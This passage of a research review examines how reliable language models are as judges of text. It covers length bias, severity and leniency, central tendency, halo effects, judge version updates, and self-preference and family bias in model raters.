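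Word count alone correlates with the human verbosity scores at .44, compared with .53 for the three expensive models used as judges. When word count is held constant, the correlation between the judges and people falls from .53 to about .33, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 25 models. The judges' scores may reflect something beyond length, but this study gives little evidence that they do.

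The model judges' preference for long replies varied by trait, so checking for length bias on one trait gives little information about the others. Their responsiveness scores for single replies correlated with word count at only .13, compared with .23 for human raters. Heavy formatting and exclamation marks made little difference to either group's scores.

### When judges agree with the models' self-descriptions

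The study's most worrying result was for responsiveness. The models' questionnaire scores for this trait correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings, although people and judges agreed at .59. For the other four traits, the questionnaire scores had no clear relationship with the judges' ratings.

A researcher without human raters might find a correlation of .53 between a questionnaire and a model judge and take it as support for both. But this reasoning may be circular. Language models produced both sets of scores, which may be why they agree, even if neither captures what readers notice.

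Contreras tested whether the three correlations could come from one shared cause. Suppose a model's real responsiveness is the only thing that the self-reports, the human ratings and the judges' ratings have in common, and that everything else in each set of scores is unrelated error. Let s, h and j be the correlations of the three sets with real responsiveness, all of them positive. The correlation between any two sets is then the product of their two values:

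self-report and human = s × h

self-report and judge = s × j

human and judge = h × j

Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j², which is the first correlation multiplied by j². Since j is a correlation, j² cannot be more than 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two:

r(self-report, human) ≥ r(self-report, judge) × r(human, judge)

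For responsiveness, the right-hand side is .53 × .59, or .31. Contreras reports .32, calculated before rounding the inputs. The observed correlation is .18, about .14 lower. This would be impossible under a single shared cause, because solving for j² gives .31 ÷ .18, or about 1.7, which would mean that real responsiveness explained 170% of the variation in the judges' scores.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall. It lowers h, but h appears once on each side of the inequality, so both sides shrink in the same proportion. A shortfall this size must come from either chance or something extra that the judges and the self-reports share.

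### Why 25 models cannot settle it

The shortfall could well be due to chance. By the usual formula for 25 cases, the 95% confidence interval around .18 runs from about −.23 to .54, which includes the .31 that a single cause would require. Contreras bootstrapped the shortfall itself, repeatedly drawing 25 models at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and recalculating. The 95% interval for the difference between .18 and the bound ran from −.36 to +.07, which includes zero, so he could not reject the single cause.

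A simpler test checks only whether the self-reports correlate more closely with the judges' ratings than with people's. The result was just under the .05 threshold (p = .042), but Contreras notes that it would not be significant after correcting for tests on five traits. He devised the analysis of the bound after the initial analyses, so it was not preregistered.

If the true shortfall is .14, researchers would need roughly 60 independent models for the interval to exclude zero even about half the time. Independent models are hard to find. Ten of these 25 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and models from one company often share training data and methods. The 25 models therefore provide less information than 25 independent models would.

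An earlier version of the paper put the correlation between self-reported and human-rated responsiveness at .04 and reported that the data formally rejected a single cause. Contreras then found that he had averaged the questionnaire items without reversing those that ran in the opposite direction from the others. Correcting this raised the correlation to .18 and weakened the rejection to what he now calls a suggestive pattern. It also removed a positive correlation between self-reported and human-rated guardedness.

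### What the judges and self-reports might share

Contreras checked whether self-reports and judge ratings correlate because both depend on a certain style. When he held constant each model's average reply length, formatting and use of exclamation marks, the correlation rose from .53 to .67, so these surface features do not explain it. He suggests, without direct evidence, that the judges and the models they rate have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

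The judges might instead be detecting something that the human raters missed. The raters were online workers who each had two practice items, and they agreed less about responsiveness than about any of the other four traits. Judging whether advice about unidentified pills fits a parent's situation may require knowledge that few of them had. In that case the extra variation in the judges' scores would accurately reflect how well a reply serves the user, though it would still be error when predicting how ordinary readers perceive the reply.

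The questionnaire suggests a different explanation. In its published scoring key, a model scores higher on responsiveness the more it disagrees with any of the 29 responsiveness statements, even though some of them nearly contradict each other. For example, one describes following instructions exactly even when another approach would work better, and another describes treating instructions as a starting point. A model that rejects blunt claims about itself, whatever their content, would therefore appear highly responsive. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may make the questionnaire look more consistent than it is, though he found only small gaps between statements originally written in opposite directions.

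So the .53 may link the judges' ratings to the way models answer questionnaires, rather than to self-reported responsiveness. The verbosity items are more straightforward, since many describe adding unrequested context or warnings, which is close to what the raters scored. This may be one reason self-reports came closest to the human ratings on verbosity.

A new questionnaire with balanced wording could separate these explanations, as could human raters who know the subject of each reply. Researchers could also rewrite the replies in a uniform style before the judges see them. If the correlation with self-reports remained, a shared taste in style would be a less likely cause.

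### Limits of the study

Contreras had no grant, though several AI companies gave him credits for running the models. He released his data and scoring rules so others can check them, and he discloses the scoring error. But he worked alone, writing the statements, naming the traits and choosing how many there were.

People and judges may also agree partly because they received similar coaching. People practised with feedback based on reference scores, and the judges saw four hand-scored examples. If Contreras supplied both sets of scores, as seems likely, he taught both groups to interpret each statement the same way. This is good practice when raters need a common standard, but it means the correlation of .51 may be higher than it would be between an uncoached judge and ordinary chatbot users.

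The 20 prompts are the narrowest part of the design. Contreras took them from an earlier set and matched them to the five traits afterwards. They contain at most two turns of conversation, whereas many people talk to chatbots for much longer. When he used only the four prompts aimed at responsiveness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings became −.42, but the human averages on those prompts had a reliability of about zero. Four prompts per trait were too few for people to rank the models reliably, so those ratings cannot be used to check the model judges' ranking.

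## Leniency, central tendency, halo and judge updates in audits of model raters

Contreras's comparison mainly showed whether judges and people rank chatbots in the same order. A judge can pass that check and still score every text too harshly, avoid the ends of the scale or give separate traits much the same score. Researchers have measured these errors closely in model judges of school essays, counselling replies, drawings of clocks and research proposals, but none of these audits covered personality ratings.

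### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026) ran the broadest of these audits, *LLM Judges as Raters*, and preregistered its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each essay receives five scores ("competencies") from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000.

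Eleven of the twelve judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection released in 2012. The twelfth judge's provider withdrew access partway through the study. The English essays are the better test of accuracy because two trained people independently scored each one. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them.

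### The many-facet Rasch model

A rater's average score depends on how harsh the rater is and on how good the texts were. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, estimates the two separately. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality of the text − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

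The item is what the rater scores, here one of the five competencies. The step difficulty lets some moves up the scale be harder than others, so going from 160 to 200 may be harder than going from 80 to 120. All terms are in logits, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. Sunkavalli added a term for repeated runs and set the severity of the human reference to 0.

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0, the competency a difficulty of 0.2 and the step a difficulty of 0.3. When choosing between the two adjacent scores, a rater as severe as the human reference has log-odds of 0.5 of picking the higher one, which is a 62% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a severity of 2.34, which lowers the log-odds to −1.84 and the chance to 14%. Llama 3.3 had a severity of −0.38, which raises the chance to 71%.

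The model is most useful when different raters score different texts, because it can then allow for one rater having received weaker essays. Here every judge scored every essay, and simple averages ranked the judges by severity in the same order as the model did. This agreement is a useful check because the model fitted the data poorly. It treats the five scores for an essay as separate evidence, but they were more strongly correlated than the model allows.

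### How far apart the judges were

Eleven of the twelve judges scored the Portuguese essays more harshly than the human reference did. Their average totals ranged from 30 points above the human average, for Llama 3.3, to 189 points below it, for Sonnet 4.6. That 219-point gap is equivalent to more than one scoring step on each of the five competencies.

The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56, so they hardly reflected the differences in the judges' average scores. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of .53, but their average scores were 149 points apart.

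On the English essays, every judge was harsher than the trained raters. The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned a range of 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the trained raters'.

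A judge's severity changed from one task to another. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of the Portuguese essays, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge of the English ones. Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Sunkavalli also reworded the instructions and compared the order of the judges with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. The order stayed much the same in Portuguese (.89) but changed a lot in English (.56).

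The simplest remedy is to have people score a sample of texts, called anchors, and subtract the judge's average error on them from its other scores. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' typical error was 191 points without adjustment, 167 with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Most of the error therefore did not come from a fixed offset, and more anchors would not have removed it.

Severity matters most when a fixed cut-off decides the outcome. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite judged them. Adjustment with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the adjusted judge then passed 16% that should have failed. A researcher who calls a text "extraverted" whenever a judge scores it above 3 would face the same problem.

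### Lenient ratings of counselling replies

Model judges can also be lenient. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found mostly leniency when they asked four models to rate replies to people seeking mental health support. The data covered 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three people with psychiatric training and the four models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The researchers left out each judge's ratings of its own replies.

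The judge's average was higher than the human average for 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality, and the difference ranged from −0.144 to +0.816 points. Both exceptions were for informativeness. Empathy had some of the largest gaps, from +0.58 for o4-mini to about +0.82 for GPT-4o. Empathy is the quality closest to a personality trait, since a reader who finds a reply warm and caring will probably call it agreeable.

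This leniency explains why the intraclass correlation for GPT-4o's ratings of empathy was .84 for consistency but .29 for absolute agreement. GPT-4o put the nine models in roughly the order the clinicians did, but it scored them much higher. These figures come from averages over 1,000 conversations, so they don't show that GPT-4o could rank individual replies.

Leniency this strong also makes a judge less able to tell good replies apart. GPT-4o's empathy scores averaged 4.78, while the clinicians' averaged 3.96. The scale stops at 5, so GPT-4o could not add the full 0.82-point difference to replies that the clinicians had scored above 4.18. Its scores had to bunch near the top, and subtracting a constant would not separate them.

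The consistency figures for safety were only .26 to .69, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that models may lack the expertise to judge it. But the clinicians' averages for the nine models lay between 4.46 and 4.96. Such a narrow range probably lowered the consistency figures, as with agreeableness in the conversations that Nagao and colleagues generated, so those figures are weak evidence of whether the judges could recognise an unsafe reply.

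The judges of essays and counselling replies may have differed because of the rubric, the models or the writing. Chatbots write fluent, considerate prose and students often do not, so a judge that favours polished writing would rate chatbots' replies leniently and students' essays harshly. Neither audit tested this explanation. ChatGPT's positivity bias on the Czech letters shows that judges can also be lenient with ordinary people's writing.

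### Avoiding the ends of the scale

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied central tendency in a medical test where the extreme scores matter most. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. The researchers chose 597 drawings with almost equal numbers at each score, so that a judge could not do well by guessing the most common score. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the images using a written rubric.

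GPT-5 was within one point of the clinicians' score for 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best image classifier trained on the same kind of data. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and it gave the top score to only 22% of the drawings that should have received it. Gemini and Claude made the same kind of error more severely.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge that gets a 0 or a 5 wrong can only err towards the middle of the scale. The trained classifier faced the same limit, so it is a useful comparison. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the classifier's, a real difference but a smaller one than the raw counts suggest.

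Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they added 30 scored example drawings, five for each score. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on those that deserved a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The examples reduced central tendency but did not remove it, and they helped least with the most impaired patients.

The second change tested whether medical language made the models cautious. The researchers removed every clinical term and described the task as rating image quality. The scores became worse overall, and GPT-5 recognised only 5% of the drawings that deserved a 5. The researchers suggest that during training, models may have picked up human raters' reluctance to give extreme scores, but they did not test this.

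In the essay audit, judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this apparently strong central tendency is regression to the mean. Some essays are in the top fifth because the human rater was too generous, and any second rater would tend to score them lower.

Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by sorting them according to the first trained rater's scores and comparing the judges with the second rater, so that the first rater's chance errors no longer counted against the judges. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but not on the third, and they exaggerated differences on the fourth. Central tendency is therefore common but not universal, and measuring it properly requires two human ratings per text.

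### Reading halo from the residuals

A rater's scores for separate qualities normally correlate even without halo, because people who write well tend to do several things well. The Rasch model can allow for this because it gives an expected score for every combination of essay, judge and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. If a judge tends to score an essay's language higher than expected when it scores the argument higher than expected, the residuals for argument and language correlate. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

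By this measure, the judges' average halo on the Portuguese essays was .26, and individual judges ranged from .15 to .49. The preregistered comparison was with the trained raters of the English essays, whose average was about .15. The judges' average was higher by slightly more than the planned margin of .10, but the comparison mixed two languages, two rubrics and two sets of students.

Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two of the English sets on the same qualities as the trained raters and analysed both groups together, and the result reversed.

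| Essay set | Judges' halo, median | Judges' halo, range | First trained rater | Second trained rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 | .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 | .59 |

The human raters' halo was .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone and .36 to .59 when he analysed the same scores together with the judges'. This is probably because the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's scores, and with eleven judges and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the judges. When a person disagrees with the judges about a whole essay, all of that person's residuals for it move in the same direction, which looks like halo. The method therefore can't distinguish spillover between qualities from an independent opinion of the text.

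Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that he might not have run the second analysis if the first had gone against his hypothesis. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request instead of all five at once, median halo fell from .31 to .16. Nagao and colleagues asked their judge for all five personality traits in one reply, so separate requests might change their results too.

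### Repeating a judge's score

Researchers often run a judge several times and average the scores. Sunkavalli measured what this achieves with a statistic called dependability, which shows how closely the average of k runs would match another average of k runs by the same judge:

dependability = variance between essays ÷ (variance between essays + variance between runs ÷ k)

The audit's overall variances, 13,716 for essays and 1,877 for runs, give a dependability of .88 for a single run and .96 for an average of three runs. Nine judges reached .80 with one run, and the others needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

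The dependability formula has no term for the judge's severity, so a judge that scores every essay 189 points too low can still have perfect dependability. Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors with the error between two trained raters. The best judge's error was smaller than this on only one of the four sets, and on another it was nearly twice as large (3.54 against 1.88 points).

### Replacing the judge model

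Companies update their models often, so a researcher who repeats a study a few months later may have to use a different judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity differed within every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school had graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the second year's students would have seemed 0.74 standard deviations weaker than equally able students from the first.

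Average severity is only one of the things that can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score as the result of several steps:

score = g(weights × criteria + offset)

The judge assesses the text on several criteria, weights the assessments, adds an offset and uses a function g to convert the total into a number on the scale. A new version of the judge may change the offset, which shifts the origin of the scale but keeps the texts in the same order. It may change the weights, so that some pairs of texts swap ranks. Or g may become flat, so that different texts receive the same number.

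Zhang and Yang tested this with 348 machine-learning research proposals and three pairs of open models, whose files they could keep fixed. They report changes in average score in standard deviations.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score, main pool | Kendall's tau between versions | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | .61 | 37% |
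| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 harsher, within chance | .51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | .18 | 59% |

Qwen's scores mainly shifted by a constant amount between versions. Gemma's average score changed little, but its ranking changed. The newer version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so an adjustment based on the average would have missed both changes.

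The new version of Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although its written reasons were specific to each one. A judge's reasons can therefore look careful even when its scores contain almost no information. When asked to list defects instead of giving a score, the model still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt brought back some of the variation in scores, and the collapse did not occur when the model scored computer code.

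Not all of the turnover in the top 30% came from the update, because even the same model ranks the proposals differently when it scores them again. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by rescoring the proposals with each version. The update added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

They also gave old and new judges identical background facts about each proposal, to test whether the newer models simply knew more. This narrowed the gap by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

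### Testing a new judge on frozen texts

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small set of anchors before using its scores. Their set had 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 flawed and 24 typical. The test takes about 200 requests, and they compare the results with the old judge's scores in a fixed order.

| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or the average scores for sound and flawed texts differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge's scores |
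| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than each agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore the old texts with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of texts fall on the other side of the cut-off | Recalibrate using the anchors |

The order matters because recalibration cannot repair the first two problems. When a judge gives nearly every text a 7, adjusting the scores cannot show which of those texts were better. If two texts received the same old score but different new ones, no formula that uses only the old score can predict both new scores.

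The researchers set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the test indicated a need for recalibration. In a larger set of proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations harsher, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced this to 19%. The test also indicated a need for recalibration between two DeepSeek models, but the researchers did not check that result on a larger set.

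The ranking check seems too strict as written. On the larger pool, the two versions in all three open pairs, including Qwen, agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Following the table literally would therefore require rescoring for Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a case for recalibration. The anchors can also be misleading. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than its predecessor on the anchors but only 0.11 harsher on the pool, and adjustments fitted to the anchors made its predicted scores less accurate.

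Sunkavalli's simpler check rescores the same anchor essays with both versions and tests whether the average has changed. It would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time with 20 essays. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Because the check tests only the average, it could miss a change like Gemma's.

### Applying the results to trait ratings

Some of these results follow from arithmetic and hold whatever the judge scores. A constant error, like Judge A's extra point in the earlier example, does not change correlations or the difference between two groups of texts. It matters when a researcher compares the scores with human norms, a fixed cut-off or another judge's scores. A judge update halfway through a project would look like a change in the personality of the texts.

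This holds only if the error is constant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that errors linked to the variable under study can bias a result even when a model labels 95% of texts correctly. The models' comparisons of men and women on Facebook had this problem.

Halo makes separate traits look alike in any kind of rating, but its pattern may differ for personality. A favourable impression of an essay raises the scores for all five competencies, whereas a favourable impression of a person usually lowers the score for neuroticism and raises the scores for the other Big Five traits. GPT-4's ratings of the stories in Jiang and colleagues' study fit this pattern on four of the five traits. A separate leniency for each trait could also explain the ratings, and average scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

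The Rasch analysis would also need to change. It assumes that a text has a single underlying quality, which is reasonable for essays but not for five traits that are meant to be distinct. Researchers would have to fit a separate model for each trait, with several rubric statements as the items. They could then check whether a judge's residuals for one trait correlate with its residuals for another.

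An experiment would give clearer evidence of halo. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for it by asking a model to rate one attribute of something, then adding a favorable or unfavorable description of an unrelated attribute and asking again. For personality, a researcher could add a sentence showing that a narrator is tidy and see whether the judge's extraversion score changes. Human readers should rate both versions too, because they may also infer one trait from another.

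There is some direct evidence of leniency in trait ratings. *Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models for text-based Personality Assessment from Asynchronous Video Interviews* reports that models tend to assign higher than average personality scores to interview texts, and attributes their low validity to this tendency. But GPT-4 rated Facebook users as less conscientious and agreeable than they rated themselves. Audits therefore need to measure the direction and size of the bias for each trait and each kind of text, by comparing model ratings with human ratings of the same texts.

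The frozen-anchor test could be useful for judges of personality, using texts that human readers have rated low, middling and high on each trait. Its thresholds would need resetting, because some judges are told to give a particular score when they are unsure. Nagao and colleagues told their judge to choose 3 when the evidence was weak, and 3s could easily make up more than half of the scores for short or neutral texts. Under Zhang and Yang's rule, this would count as a loss of resolution even if the judge was following its instructions.

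## Whether model judges favour their own text

The audits measured errors that a judge makes on any text. A judge may also score a text differently depending on which model wrote it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text by others. Family bias is the same tendency towards text by related models, such as smaller or older versions from the same company. Either would distort comparisons between chatbots. Researchers disagree about how large self-preference is and what causes it.

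### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one test the model had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders, because the order often decided the answer. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the order was swapped.

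GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could do this only when the other summary was written by a person. The models also tended to rate their own summaries as better, and they may have been right. But when two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one from each model, their rates of choosing themselves added up to more than 100%. If one model chose its own summary in 70% of pairs and the other did so in 60%, they disagreed in at least 30% of pairs, and they cannot both have been right in those.

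The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose linearly with recognition. Training on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, gave results on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence, not proof, that recognition causes preference. The training taught the models to identify their own summary by answering "1" or "2", and the question about quality used the same format, so the models may have carried the habit over.

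In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary that carried their own name, although another author had written it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated labels from writing style by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Among selections of matched quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Researchers should therefore hide authorship from judges, though this cannot help if the style of a text reveals its author.

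### Favouring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in 2024, offered a different explanation. A model may favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable to it. Perplexity measures this. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and perplexity is low when those probabilities are high:

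perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. They took pairs that included a judge's own reply and compared the judge's choices with the human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its reply, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested, and three of the others had slightly negative differences.

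This measure can make a fair judge look biased when its own replies are usually better. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better reply in 95% of pairs, and human voters picked the better reply 90% of the time. People would then vote for GPT-4's reply in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the data. Most votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that was always right would disagree with them. That judge's bias score would be about .67, higher than GPT-4's actual .520. GPT-4's score therefore shows that it disagreed with the voters more often when they rejected its reply, but not that it was wrong.

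To test the perplexity explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by how much more predictable one reply was than the other. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable reply, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the judges also chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But they could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

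A model might recognise its own text by how predictable the text is, in which case the recognition and familiarity explanations would describe the same process.

### Separating bias from quality

Summaries and conversations have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell a biased preference from a justified one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, because a program can check the answers. Each of eleven open models judged its own answers against those of the same seven other models. The analysis of accuracy kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

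Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, and they chose their own answers more often. Most of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Having the judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this tendency.

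Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in judges that check a text against yes-or-no criteria. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a judge equally lenient towards all models would score 1. On a programming test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On a test of following simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few clearly differed from 1.

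The ratio of 20 probably reflects more than favouritism. If GPT-5 submits a program that fails, the program contains a mistake that GPT-5 did not detect when writing it and may well not detect when judging it. Other models' programs often fail for reasons that GPT-5 can detect.

### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than a reference model and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and repeated the measurement. If the judge was just as likely to choose the substitute, it was judging those questions badly rather than favouring its own text.

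The researchers applied this control to four earlier designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. For open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, they followed *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and used the majority vote of three unrelated models to determine which answer was better. The table shows some of the results. The stand-in column is the judge's rate for its own answers minus the reported difference.

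| Judge and task | Cases | Chose its own worse answer | Chose a stand-in's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

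Roytburg and colleagues conclude that judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure appears to be a plain average of percentage reductions, some of them over 100% because the judge chose its own answers less often than it chose the stand-ins. Capping those reductions at 100% gives an average of about 85%. Results varied widely between judges, with the larger Qwen models keeping a clear preference for their own answers on several tasks and many smaller models showing none.

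The result for GPT-4 seems to contradict Panickssery and colleagues, but the standard of quality is questionable because GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 overrates GPT-4's summaries, the ones it still judged worse would be unusually bad, and it would be reasonable for GPT-4 to choose the stand-ins.

The control also measures something narrower than a judge's fairness, closer to a preference for the judge's own text in particular. If a judge rewards predictable text, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, it may also reward a stand-in's predictable answer. The two preferences would then cancel in the subtraction, and the method would show no self-preference even though the judge unfairly favoured predictable text. The same would happen if the stand-ins came from the judge's own family.

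Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference less reliably than Chen and colleagues had reported. With the control in place, reasoning reduced it in some judges but increased it in the Qwen models.

### Testing for family bias

A model that never judges its own text can still be a biased judge if it is related to the model that wrote the text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges from every family compared every pair of families' replies to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own replies.

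Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing judges on replies from the same model family, asking whether Qwen's replies get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse bias with quality, because a judge should support its own family more if that family writes better replies.

| Average support, where .5 is neutral | Qwen | Yi |
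|---|---|---|
| Own judge's support for the family's replies | .620 | .497 |
| Own judge's support for other families' replies | .460 | .501 |
| Difference by the obvious method | +.160 | −.004 |
| Other three judges' support for the family's replies | .544 | .421 |
| Difference with the author held fixed | +.076 | +.076 |

The judge from each of the four families gave its own family more support than the other judges did, by 6.7 points on average. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The obvious method, which doesn't account for the strength of the replies, makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's replies were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

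The researchers then used human verdicts to check whether real differences in quality explained the lift. Including two people's verdicts in the analysis hardly changed the family effect. The two agreed on the outcome for only 266 of 400 pairs, though, so the analysis may not account for small differences in quality.

Familiarity explained more of the preference. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for replies from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Belonging to the same family raised the odds of support by about 35% when the analysis left out familiarity, and by about 12% when it was included, which was still statistically significant. This supports the perplexity explanation but leaves part of the effect unexplained, and Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

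The size of the bias also depends on the model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT and Claude judges favour other models in their own families but Llama and Mistral judges do not. Llama also had the smallest lift in the newer study, at 3.4 points. The earlier study found a bias of about 0.02 points in some judges' ratings of their own text. This is tiny, but as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in its data.

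### Why small samples leave the question open

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check that works with only one model judge. In the study, 162 people used GPT or Claude chatbots to generate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as humour and persuasiveness. As a check, three people scored a sample without knowing which model had helped.

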